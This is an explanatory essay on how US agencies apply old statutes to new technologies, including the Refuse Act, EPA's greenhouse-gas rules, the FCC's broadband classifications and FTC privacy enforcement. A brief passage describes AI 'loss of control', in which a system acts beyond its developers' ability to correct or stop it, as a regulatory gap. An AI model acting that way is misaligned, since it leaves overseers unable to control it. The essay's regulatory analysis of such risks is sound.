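# How agencies apply old statutes to new technologies, and where AI oversight gaps open

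## What it means to repurpose a statute, and how a gap opens

Repurposing a statute means applying it to a technology or risk that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote it. Governments usually deal with new things this way first, because the old law is already in force and a new one can take years. American regulators applied telephone law to the internet and plant pest laws to genetically engineered crops, and they have applied laws about consumer deception, medical devices and exports to artificial intelligence. Sometimes the old law works for decades. In other cases it covers only part of the problem and leaves an oversight gap, which is a risk that no agency has both the duty and the power to address.

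A US federal agency gets its mandate, meaning its duties and powers, from statutes passed by Congress. It has no general authority to protect the public. The statutory hook is the few words that bring a thing or an activity within the agency's power, such as "air pollutant" or "navigable waters". An agency that cannot show that a new danger falls under such a phrase cannot act against it, however serious the danger.

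An agency that finds authority in an old statute can use it in several ways. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014), a law-review study of environmental and electricity regulation, gives examples of most of them. A rule binds a whole class of firms, normally after the agency has published a proposal and taken comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Transportation used one in 2010 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. Guidance explains how the agency reads the law. It is not binding in the way a rule is, and officials can issue or withdraw it quickly. Where a licence or permit is required, the firm must get approval before it builds or sells. In many parts of the country, the Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. An order directs or authorises a particular party, as when the Federal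 Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) allowed a single power generator in 1990 to charge market prices. (FERC also calls its general rules "orders".) In an enforcement case, the agency or a prosecutor pursues someone for what they have already done.

Agencies cannot simply substitute one form of regulation for another. Officials can reinterpret an old term, but they cannot read a licensing scheme into a statute that contains none. An agency that can only bring enforcement cases acts after the harm has occurred.

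### A navigation law turned against pollution

Congress passed the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 to keep waterways open to shipping. Section 10 prohibited the "creation of any obstruction to the navigable capacity" of US waters. Section 13, which lawyers call the Refuse Act, made it unlawful to "throw, discharge, or deposit" refuse into navigable waters, and its wording also referred to obstructed navigation. The Army Corps of Engineers could permit a discharge if it would not injure anchorage and navigation. According to Michael Herz's *New Wine, Old Bottles, and a Do-Nothing Congress* (2015), these provisions worked as anyone would expect for two-thirds of a century.

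People worried about river pollution then read the word "refuse" to cover the waste that factories discharged through their pipes. Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, traces this reading to individual prosecutors in the 1960s; the Justice and Interior Departments adopted it later, under President Nixon. In December 1970 Nixon issued an executive order that built a sweeping pollution permit programme on section 13. He remarked that the act's potential for this purpose "has only recently been recognized". Legal writers immediately disagreed about the move. Wallach cites two 1971 articles, one that applauded it and one that accused its supporters of distorting the statute.

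The statute's wording could be applied to pollution, but its test for a permit concerned anchorage and navigation, and a discharge can poison fish without affecting ships. Herz reports that the 1970 programme never quite took hold. The Clean Water Act of 1972 replaced it with a permit system designed for pollution. Repurposing the older statute still mattered, because the prosecutors and the president had changed the status quo from which Congress started, and Wallach finds their influence in the structure of the 1972 law.

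### Drift, conversion and layering

Political scientists have named the steps in this process, largely by studying the welfare state, where citizens seemed to be losing protection although legislators had repealed very little. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called one mechanism policy drift, in which a rule stays the same while the world changes, so its effect shrinks or shifts. A clear example is the federal minimum wage, which Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015) use in *Drift and conversion*. Congress sets the wage in dollars and does not index it to inflation, so rising prices reduce its value until Congress sets a new figure.

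Drift can happen without anyone intending it, but often someone benefits from it and works to keep it going. Hacker's example is a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a 1974 law on workplace benefits. The clause exempted health plans that employers financed themselves from state regulation, and hardly anyone noticed it at the time. Employers then set up such plans in large numbers. After that, they only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was far easier than passing a law of their own. In 2004 Hacker allowed that drift may sometimes be wholly inadvertent. The 2015 chapter defines it more narrowly, as political actors deliberately holding a policy in place. The wider definition suits technology better, since a law can fall behind an invention before anyone has a stake in keeping the law unchanged.

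Conversion means turning an existing rule or institution to a new purpose without new legislation. Hacker and colleagues illustrate it with the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress aimed the act at business trusts that were "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too. The example shows that conversion can serve any cause, since Wallach cites evidence that Congress meant to leave labour out of the law altogether. The reinvention of the Refuse Act was also conversion, as is most of what agencies do when they repurpose a statute.

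In layering, legislators add new rules on top of old ones that stay in force. Hacker's example is the tax subsidy for private retirement accounts, which conservatives created and expanded alongside the public pension system because they could not dismantle that system outright. The Clean Water Act also fits this description, because Congress created a new permit programme and left the 1899 refuse provision in the US Code.

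Observers easily miss changes of this kind. In *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) offered a typology of them and complained in the introduction that scholars either understated change or treated all of it as minor adjustment. In *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, Thelen (2009) describes the missing category, "gradual transformation", in which small steps add up to a different institution. Her own case is German vocational training. An authoritarian government laid its foundation in 1897, partly to strengthen independent artisans against a revolutionary labour movement. By the late twentieth century, the same system had become central to cooperation between employers and unions, and its most important revisions had come outside periods of war and regime change.

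Hacker also predicts which mechanism will dominate, based on how much discretion a policy leaves to the people who run it, how strong its supporters are, and how hard it is to pass a new law.

| | Policy is hard to adapt from within | Policy is easy to adapt from within |
|---|---|---|
| New legislation is hard to pass | Drift | Conversion |
| New legislation is easier to pass | Layering | Formal revision or repeal |

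Applied to regulation instead of welfare, the table suggests that when Congress is stuck, agencies will convert their broad statutes while their narrow ones drift. Regulators often experience this drift as an oversight gap. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) observe in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that drift is hard to prove because the concept is built on inaction. Claims that nobody is overseeing a new technology call for the same caution.

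### Why Congress stopped updating its statutes

Freeman and Spence treat the top row of that table as the normal condition of modern American government, though it was not always so. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, filled gaps in it in 1977, and added an acid rain programme in 1990. By 2014, when Freeman and Spence wrote, scientists had reached a consensus on the causes of climate change, but Congress had not amended the act again.

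Freeman and Spence's explanation is polarisation, which they illustrate with a simple model of two chambers. In the first, members' views form a bell curve, so some members of the left-leaning party sit to the right of some members of the right-leaning one. In the second, the two parties cluster at opposite poles. In both, the majority controls the agenda and the minority can filibuster. Moving an existing policy towards the centre is much harder in the second chamber, because the centre is far from what either party wants and one of them will block the change. Political scientists call the range of policies that nobody can move the "gridlock interval". In the voting data that Freeman and Spence use, moderates fell from more than 30 per cent of both chambers of Congress in 1970 to less than 10 per cent. The system also already had many points at which someone could stop a bill, a feature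 that Farrell (2005) stressed in *Layering and Drift* when discussing Hacker's work.

A crisis can still break the deadlock, as the 2008 crash did when it led to the Dodd–Frank Act on finance. But crises now lead to legislation less reliably. In 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, Congress passed an oil pollution act with new requirements for tankers and new liability rules. After the 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the worst oil spill in US history, Congress left the regulatory and liability system unchanged, even though a presidential commission had recommended legislation.

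### Two agencies and the problem of fit

Agencies then face what Freeman and Spence call problems of "fit" between an older statute and present circumstances. The statute's wording may not suit the new problem, or the wording may be adequate but the thresholds and procedures attached to it are not.

EPA faced the second difficulty. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Many people expected Congress to respond by either creating a programme specifically for greenhouse gases or removing them from EPA's authority. The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but it stalled in the Senate, and EPA proceeded under the 1990 text. It found that greenhouse gases from new cars endanger health or welfare. That finding required EPA to set standards for cars, which the agency interpreted as triggering permit requirements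 for factories and power plants.

Congress had set the permit thresholds at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, which made sense for conventional pollution. But greenhouse gases are emitted in vastly greater quantities, so applying the thresholds literally would have required millions of small sources to get permits, including large apartment complexes and modest-sized farms. EPA responded by narrowing its own jurisdiction. Its 2010 "Tailoring Rule" raised the threshold for most sources to 100,000 tons.

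In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down the rule, holding that an agency may not rewrite a clear number in a statute. It did allow EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants. Justice Antonin Scalia said when he announced the decision that EPA had wanted to cover the sources of 86 per cent of greenhouse gases from stationary sources, and would be able to cover the sources of 83 per cent.

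FERC's statute had more flexible wording. The Federal Power Act of 1935 requires wholesale electricity rates to be "just and reasonable" and nondiscriminatory. For about sixty years, regulators applied that standard by calculating a utility's costs and adding a fair return. As competition grew, FERC decided that a market price could also be just and reasonable. It began with individual firms, and it got utilities to open their transmission lines to rivals as a "voluntary" concession when they sought approval for mergers. Congress ratified some of this in 1992. In 1996, FERC issued a general rule that opened the wholesale market nationwide.

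The 1935 act's flexible wording was less help when the market failed. During the California crisis of 2000 and 2001, wholesale prices rose to more than fifty times their historical norm, partly because sellers withheld power to create scarcity. The act gave FERC, the buyers and the courts no way to separate an unjust price from one that was merely high. In 2005 Congress directed FERC to police manipulation with an approach borrowed from securities law. Freeman and Spence found no other case in their sample in which Congress resolved an agency's dilemma.

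So agencies can stretch a phrase like "just and reasonable" but not a figure like 250 tons, though the phrase leaves more for officials and judges to dispute. Freeman and Spence also argue that agencies do not "go for broke". Instead, agencies move in steps, withdraw proposals that meet broad opposition (FERC dropped a plan for a standard market design), and sometimes give up power they could have claimed. Freeman and Spence's two histories support this well, but it is weaker as a general claim because they picked the fields they knew best and followed agencies that had decided to act. An agency that looked at a new problem and quietly left it alone would not appear in a study of adaptation.

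Freeman and Spence also think that agencies *should* do the updating. They argue that the Congress that passed the statute put the agency in charge of it, and that agencies are nimbler than Congress, more accountable than courts and more expert than both. Guido Calabresi, the judge whose 1982 book framed the modern debate on obsolete statutes, disagreed. He thought agency officials had neither the training nor the independence to declare a law out of date. Herz describes Freeman and Spence's position as a theory of the second best. That seems fair, because their case for stretching an old statute depends on the absence of a well-made new one and weakens wherever Congress is able to act.

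### What judges make of a stretched statute

According to Wallach, officials who think the law handles a problem badly can blame weak enforcement, a mistaken interpretation, or the lack of any suitable law. Their choice determines who can act, because an agency can correct an interpretation by itself, but only Congress can pass a missing law. Supporters of a new interpretation therefore insist that they are only applying the law as written, while opponents accuse them of avoiding a vote in Congress that they would lose.

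Text, purpose and legislative history often fail to settle how an old law applies to something new. Wallach argues that judges then consider whether Congress is able to deal with the matter. If they think it is, they tend to reject the new reading as an attempt to bypass the legislature, but if they think Congress is deadlocked, they are more willing to accept the reading as a pragmatic substitute for legislation. He uses this idea to reconcile the Supreme Court's refusal in 2000 to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco under its existing statute with the Court's 2007 greenhouse gas ruling, two decisions that other scholars had found hard to explain together.

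When a court lets an agency repurpose a statute this way, the agency's new power comes with definitions and thresholds that legislators wrote for something else, and they fit the new use poorly. That mismatch is why EPA ended up arguing about apartment buildings.

The theory is inferred from what judges did, since they seldom write that they are siding with an agency because Congress is broken, and two famous cases are a narrow base for it. Wallach also acknowledged that judges will not openly flout the text. The 2014 tonnage case crossed that limit, and EPA lost on the tonnage number even though Congress was as deadlocked on climate as before. The Supreme Court has since moved further from the tolerance he described. It ended Chevron deference, the rule from 1984 to 2024 that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the major questions doctrine, it has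 also demanded clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

Courts never review some agencies' readings of statutes. The Treasury used its fund for stabilising the dollar's exchange rate to guarantee loans to Mexico in 1995 and US money market funds in 2008. Wallach notes that apparently nobody had standing to sue, so no court has ruled on what the statute permits. A bold interpretation may last because it is sound, or only because no one can challenge it.

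### Four questions for any case

These histories suggest four questions to ask whenever an agency meets a new technology with an old law.

1. Do the words reach the thing?
2. Does the agency have a suitable tool, such as approval before sale, compulsory reports or recall?
3. Is anyone responsible for what falls between agencies?
4. Does the reading survive the courts and a change of government?

Public argument tends to consider only whether a statute's wording covers the new use. The wording of the Refuse Act and the Clean Air Act did, but both laws then ran into trouble because of their permits, which were based on navigation under the first and tons emitted under the second. The right tool depends on the harm. A fine afterwards may be enough if people can undo the damage, but otherwise the agency needs to see the product before it goes on sale. An agency that cannot compel reports may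 never hear of the damage.

California's electricity crisis shows how a problem can fall between two active regulators. FERC regulated wholesale prices and the state regulated retail prices, but neither had authority over both. Because the state had capped retail prices, most households saw no increase during the crisis and had little reason to use less power while the wholesale price soared.

How long a policy lasts depends partly on its form. A new administration can withdraw guidance or revoke an executive order in a day, but it must normally repeal a rule through the same slow procedure used to adopt it. It can also reinterpret a statute. EPA resisted regulating greenhouse gases under one president and embraced the task under the next, under the same statutory text. Freeman and Spence expected readings that survived in court to be hard to reverse because firms would already have adapted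 to them, but the later history of EPA's climate rules has not matched that forecast.

### Why general-purpose AI is a hard case

Congress has organised most American regulation by product and by sector. One agency regulates drugs and medical devices, another regulates aircraft, and several regulate banks, each under statutes that name the subject it covers. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into products in many sectors. A firm that puts such a model into software for reading X-rays falls under the FDA's authority, while a lender that uses the same model to screen applicants answers to financial regulators. The underlying model belongs to neither sector, so if it has a flaw, each agency sees only the effects in its own field.

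Product law mostly applies once a company offers something for sale, but a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally for months before there is a product to inspect. The risk that fits older statutes worst is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the control of those responsible for it and they cannot readily correct or stop it. This could happen in a hospital, a bank or the developer's own data centre. Those statutes do not mention it, so an agency that wants to act under one of them has to rely on provisions written for other problems.

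## The internet, 1966–2025: telephone categories and a general consumer-protection standard

Two federal agencies did most of the internet regulation in the United States, and both started from statutes older than the electronic computer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had the Communications Act of 1934, which gives different duties to different kinds of company, so it first had to decide what kind of service an internet connection was. It changed its answer several times, until a court took that decision away from the agency in January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost any business, which it used to build what became the country's main body of privacy law.

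### Where the telephone ended and the computer began

The FCC's difficulty began in the 1960s, when businesses started renting time on distant computers and reaching them over telephone lines. Telephone companies were common carriers, which Title II of the 1934 act requires to serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, charge "just and reasonable" rates and avoid unreasonable discrimination among customers. Computer firms had no such duties, and it was unclear which rules applied to a service that used both a telephone line and a computer. The FCC opened its first Computer Inquiry in 1966, and in 1971 it decided to leave "data processing" unregulated and keep "communications" under Title II. Where a service mixed the two, officials would ask which part predominated. That test became harder to apply as telephone companies put computers inside their own networks.

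In 1980, the second inquiry, *Computer II*, drew a clearer distinction between "basic" and "enhanced" services. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, described it in *Verizon v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014). Basic services only moved information from one place to another, while enhanced services used computer processing to act on what the customer sent. Telephone calls were basic. The services that connected customers to the internet were enhanced, and the FCC put no Title II duties on the firms that sold them.

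The FCC did regulate the transmission lines that carried enhanced services. A company such as AT&T that owned lines had to sell enhanced services through a separate company and offer its lines to competitors on common-carrier terms. Some version of this regime lasted for more than twenty years, and it allowed America Online to reach customers over telephone companies' lines.

Congress adopted the FCC's distinction in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and renamed the two categories. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the definitions in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). "Telecommunications" is the transmission of information the user chooses, between points the user chooses, without changing the information's form or content. A "telecommunications service" is the offering of telecommunications to the public for a fee. An "information service" is "the offering of a capability" for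 storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications".

A company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier for that service. Besides the duties over rates and discrimination, it must pay into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet access and let other carriers connect to its network. A company that provides an information service has none of these obligations. The FCC can waive Title II requirements that it finds unnecessary, but it cannot impose common-carrier duties on information services.

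The definitions overlap, since every information service reaches the customer through telecommunications. This caused little trouble in 1996, when more than 90 per cent of online households used dial-up. The customer's computer telephoned an internet provider, which was usually a different firm from the telephone company. In 1998 the FCC told Congress that internet access was an information service, and it classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over a telephone line, as a telecommunications service. Then cable companies began selling the line and internet access together for one monthly price, and the FCC had to decide what they were "offering".

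### From *Brand X* to *Mozilla*

In 2002, the FCC decided that a cable company selling internet access offered a "single, integrated information service", even if it owned the line into the customer's house. Brand X, a small internet provider in California, wanted cable companies to have common-carrier duties, which would have let it sell its own service over their wires. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005).

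The majority found the word "offering" ambiguous. It could refer only to the finished product that the customer perceives, as a dealer offers a car and not an engine and a chassis. Justice Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria that delivers pizzas cannot claim that it does not offer delivery. Under Chevron deference, the majority had to decide only whether the FCC's reading was reasonable, not which reading was better, and it upheld the 2002 classification. The FCC then moved DSL into the same category in 2005 and mobile broadband in 2007.

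Brand X left open what the FCC could still do about companies it had just exempted. The concern was net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should treat traffic from all sources alike. Supporters feared, in the D.C. Circuit's examples, that Comcast might slow down a newspaper's website to send readers to Comcast's own news pages, or that a provider might degrade one search engine because a rival had paid for priority. In 2005 the FCC issued a policy statement that consumers were entitled to reach the lawful content of their choice and run the applications they wanted.

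Two years later, Comcast customers discovered that the company was interfering with programs that let users share large files directly with each other. Comcast said it was managing scarce capacity. In 2008, the FCC ruled that Comcast had violated federal policy and ordered the company to disclose how it was changing its practices. The FCC based its authority on section 4(i) of the 1934 act, which allows the agency to "perform any and all acts" necessary to carry out its functions.

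The FCC had a precedent from cable television. In the 1960s it restricted cable systems to protect the local broadcasters it licensed, although its statute gave it no express power over cable. The Supreme Court approved in 1968, allowing regulation that was "reasonably ancillary" to the FCC's responsibilities for broadcasting. The Court limited that power in 1979, when it struck down rules that made cable systems open channels to the public. The FCC continued to regulate cable through its broadcasting responsibilities until Congress added a cable title to the statute in 1984.

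The FCC could not repeat this with the internet. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2010), the D.C. Circuit took the 2002 classification as given and asked which of the FCC's assigned duties the order against Comcast was ancillary to. The FCC pointed mainly to passages in which Congress had described national policy. The court held that a statement of policy assigns no duty, and it threw out the order.

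The FCC next adopted general rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination, along with a duty to disclose network practices. This time it relied on section 706 of the 1996 act, which concerns the spread of broadband. In *Verizon* the D.C. Circuit accepted that section 706 gave the FCC real power. It also accepted the FCC's economic reasoning that an open internet encourages new services, which attract users and lead providers to build more capacity. The court upheld the disclosure rule but struck down the rules on blocking and discrimination, because they imposed common-carrier duties on broadband companies that the FCC itself had classified as something else.

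After *Verizon*, the FCC could impose the rules it wanted only by changing the classification. In 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, banned blocking, throttling and paid priority, and waived many of Title II's other requirements, including rate regulation. A divided panel upheld the order the next year. The legal publisher Justia's summary of *United States Telecom Assoc. v. FCC* (2016) shows how the panel used *Brand X* to support the opposite result. If "offering" depends on what customers think they are buying, the FCC could rely on evidence that they now saw broadband as a way to reach other companies' content.

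The FCC voted to return to the older classification in December 2017, after a change of administration, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision too. According to Justia's summary of *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019), the agency had decided that the benefits of "light-touch" regulation outweighed those of common-carrier duties, and it kept only a disclosure requirement. The court had now approved contradictory readings of the same definitions within four years. It did strike down the part of the order meant to stop states from writing their own rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Upholds FCC Deregulation of Broadband Service* (2019). The FCC could not use its main source of authority over broadband to block state rules because it had just given up that authority.

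### The Sixth Circuit's single reading

In April 2024 the FCC again reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service. Industry groups sued in several circuits, and a lottery assigned the case to the Sixth Circuit. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* that June, so the judges had to find the best reading of the statute rather than accept the FCC's reading if it was reasonable.

On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit held that broadband providers offer only an information service. It first rejected the industry groups' argument that *Brand X* already barred the FCC's 2024 order, because the Supreme Court had approved a different, specific decision from 2002 in that case. It then relied on a phrase the FCC had passed over, "offering of a capability". Under its reading, a provider offers an information service if it enables customers to retrieve information kept elsewhere, such as a film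 on Netflix's servers, even if the provider does not store or process anything itself.

The judges found support in the rest of the 1996 act. Congress had declared a policy of leaving the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and one provision described an information service that "provides access to the Internet". The judges also argued that when Congress borrowed the distinction from *Computer II*, it adopted the FCC's earlier view that internet access was an enhanced service.

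The FCC's best objection was that if enabling people to retrieve information makes something an information service, then a telephone company provides one whenever a customer calls a friend and learns something. The court answered that "information" in the statute means knowledge in a recorded form, like data on a computer. During a call, the speaker creates the words and the telephone company only transmits them. Voicemail does involve stored data, but it is an accessory that does not change what telephone service is.

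Without that answer, the court's reading of "capability" would include the telephone service for which Congress wrote Title II. The distinction is workable, and the court found older definitions that support it, but the court needed several steps to reach a meaning that the judges called plain.

The two courts also described the history differently. The Sixth Circuit wrote that the FCC treated internet access as an information service for almost twenty years. In *Verizon*, the D.C. Circuit had described DSL as broadband internet service that the FCC put under Title II in 1998 and kept there until 2005. Both courts were describing the same 1998 order, but the Sixth Circuit read it as covering only the fast line between the house and the internet provider, which is closer to how DSL worked at the time. Even so, many customers' broadband ran over lines with common-carrier duties in those years,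 so the early record is less one-sided than the Sixth Circuit's summary suggests.

Mobile broadband fell under a separate definition, which covers services connected to "the public switched network". The FCC had interpreted the phrase to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers, so that the statute would keep up with technology. The judges concluded from the word "the" that Congress had meant one particular network in 1993, the one with ten-digit telephone numbers, and that the agency could not add a second. They did not decide whether the major questions doctrine also barred the order, although an earlier panel had relied on it in suspending the order in August 2024.

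The FCC will generally have no direct role over home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Four public-interest groups that had intervened in the Sixth Circuit case decided in August 2025 not to appeal. In Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025), one of their lawyers said that the decision conflicts with rulings from two other circuits and that the groups expect to bring a future case. State laws remain in force. Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits* reports that California has accepted $1.8 billion in federal broadband money while telling the Commerce Department's telecommunications office that the state can still enforce its net neutrality law.

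### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", with exemptions for a few industries. A website that sells things is plainly in commerce, so the FTC never had to decide whether the internet was a kind of telephone. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle argues that the FTC has always been a technology agency that responds to new methods of marketing, a view that Tushnet (2016) describes in a commentary on Hoofnagle's history of the agency. Deciding what makes a practice unlawful is harder, and the FTC applies separate tests for unfairness and deception.

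Congress put the test for unfairness into the statute in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The practice causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The injury test narrowed the FTC's power over unfair practices. In the 1970s the agency had treated offence to public policy as a ground for finding a practice unfair, and it proposed to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Congress and much of the press reacted angrily. The FTC adopted the injury test in a 1980 policy statement, and the 1994 amendment made it binding. Officials may still consider public policy as evidence, but they cannot base a case mainly on it.

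The FTC's deception test comes from a 1983 policy statement. The agency must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also show that the point is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. It does not have to prove that anyone suffered harm. Tushnet notes that the agency's consumer-protection lawyers tend to regard a false statement as wrong in itself, while its economists want to see some further harm before the government acts.

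### A body of privacy law made from settlements

The FTC's first internet privacy cases were about broken promises. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of giving members' information to advertisers after promising not to share it without permission. In 2002 it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had emailed the 669 subscribers to a Prozac reminder service with all their addresses visible to every recipient. Eli Lilly had promised confidentiality, and the FTC treated its careless handling of the data as a breach of that promise.

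This method depended on a statement the company had made. In 2005 the FTC brought a case against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club after thieves copied and used its customers' card details. The FTC alleged that weak security was itself an unfair practice, regardless of what the company had promised, because it caused substantial harm that shoppers could not avoid.

BJ's settled, as almost every company in these cases did. In a settlement, the FTC publishes a complaint and an order, and the company accepts the order without admitting that it broke the law. The order often lasts twenty years and may require a privacy programme with regular outside assessments. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek penalties for breaking an order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated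 that order.

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that these documents work much like case law. They found that more than fifteen years of enforcement had produced almost no judicial decisions, yet companies studied the settlements to learn what the FTC expected and planned accordingly. Each complaint described conduct the agency considered unlawful, and later complaints built on earlier ones. Solove and Hartzog concluded that this practice had become the broadest and most influential force regulating information privacy in the country. Solove later wrote on his blog, TeachPrivacy, that the FTC's authority could extend much further than the agency had taken it.

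This is persuasive as a description of how companies and their lawyers behave. The comparison with common law is weaker. A judge hears both sides before announcing a rule, while the FTC writes both the accusation and the order, and the company often signs because fighting would cost more. Congress also limited a settlement's effect on other companies. Section 5(m) lets the FTC seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already found unlawful in a case against another firm, but not if that finding rests on a consent order.

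### *Wyndham*, *LabMD* and *AMG Capital*

The courts had little chance to review this body of law until a few companies refused to settle. Hackers broke into the computers of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that weak security could not be an "unfair" practice, and that if it could, the FTC had never said what security the law required.

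The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected both arguments in 2015. Wyndham had warned that the FTC's theory would let the agency sue a supermarket for being sloppy about banana peels. The judges answered that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped would hardly deserve immunity. They also held that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct might fail the statute's cost-benefit test, and that a company already hacked twice could see that it might. The FTC won, but the court agreed with Wyndham that past consent orders had been of little use in showing what section 5 required, which counts against the view that settlements amount to a body of law. The court found the FTC's complaints more helpful.

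An employee of LabMD, a small medical testing company, installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 patients. The FTC's administrative judge found too little proof of substantial injury and dismissed the case, according to Midpage's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The commissioners reversed the decision and ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

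The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) vacated that order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that negligent security could be unfair, but objected to the remedy. The order required LabMD to replace its whole security programme but, in words that Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) quotes, "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished". A company that breaks such an order can face fines of up to $41,484 a day, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *The LabMD Decision Reins in the FTC's Authority*, and the court thought that imposing them for missing an undefined standard would deny due process. FTC settlements had used similar language for years.

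The third case concerned the FTC's power to recover money for consumers. Beginning in the late 1970s and the 1980s, the FTC asked federal courts to make companies repay their customers under section 13(b) of its act, a 1973 clause that allows courts to issue a "permanent injunction", and lower courts agreed for decades. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender and an award of about $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court held unanimously that an injunction stops conduct and does not include repayment. The FTC can still obtain money for consumers by other routes, but in many cases it must first go through its own administrative process and then prove that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The House passed a bill to restore the power in 2021, but it died in the Senate.

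The FTC repurposed Section 13(b) of its own statute, and that use lasted about forty years until the Supreme Court read the text closely and rejected it. The three cases left the general standard intact but removed some of the tools for enforcing it. They also make a quick settlement less attractive to a company that can afford to litigate.

### When one agency's decision removes another's power

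Section 5 does not apply to "common carriers subject to the Acts to regulate commerce". Congress wrote the exemption in 1914, when the typical common carrier was a railway that already had a federal regulator. The Communications Act later became one of those acts, so the exemption covers telephone companies too. As a result, when the FCC decides what counts as a "telecommunications service", it also determines whether the FTC can act.

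The FTC sued AT&T's mobile division in 2014 for selling "unlimited" data plans and then sharply slowing the connections of customers who used a lot of data, even when the network was not congested. AT&T replied that selling telephone service made it a common carrier and therefore exempt from FTC authority in everything it did. In 2016 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, agreed that the exemption depends on a company's status. *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC*, on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, reports that the FTC and the FCC both saw a potential gap in that ruling. A company with one common-carrier business could have escaped the FTC altogether, while the FCC had no power over the company's other activities.

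A larger panel of the same court reversed the decision in 2018. According to Justia's summary of *FTC v. AT&T Mobility, LLC* (2018), the exemption protects a company only to the extent that it is providing common-carrier services. The court also held that the FCC's 2015 reclassification of mobile data did not take away the FTC's authority over AT&T's earlier conduct. The ruling closed the larger gap and confirmed that the FTC's power over broadband depends on how the FCC classifies it, as the table shows.

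| Period | Classification of broadband | FCC's power over broadband access | FTC's power over broadband access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 to June 2015 | Information service | Limited; disclosure rules from 2011 | Yes |
| June 2015 to June 2018 | Telecommunications service | Common-carrier duties and net neutrality rules | No |
| June 2018 to January 2025 | Information service (a court suspended the 2024 order before it took effect) | Mainly disclosure | Yes |
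| Since January 2025 | Information service, by court ruling | Generally none without new legislation, beyond disclosure | Yes |

In 2015, the FCC gained authority and the FTC lost it without a vote in Congress. To replace the protection that customers had lost, the FCC adopted privacy rules in October 2016 that required broadband companies to get a customer's consent before using or sharing sensitive data, including location and browsing history, and to report data breaches. The FCC based the rules on section 222 of the Communications Act, which Congress had written in 1996 mainly with telephone records in mind.

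Most of these rules never took effect. In the spring of 2017 Congress repealed them under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent regulation by simple majority and then bars the agency from issuing another in "substantially the same form". Broadband was still a telecommunications service, so the FTC had no authority over it. The FCC kept its general powers under section 222, so the oversight gap was partial, but for about fourteen months broadband companies faced no detailed federal privacy rules, and the FCC could not readily write new ones. The FTC regained its authority only when the FCC's repeal of the 2015 order took effect in June 2018.

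The effect of the 2017 vote is still in dispute. In December 2023 the FCC adopted new rules on reporting data breaches, this time for telephone companies, and industry groups argued that the rules revived part of what Congress had cancelled. A divided Sixth Circuit panel upheld the rules in *Ohio Telecom Ass'n v. FCC* (2025). One issue, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025), was the meaning of "practice" in the 1934 act, which requires a carrier's practices to be just and reasonable. In July 2026 the full court vacated the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case (*Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026).

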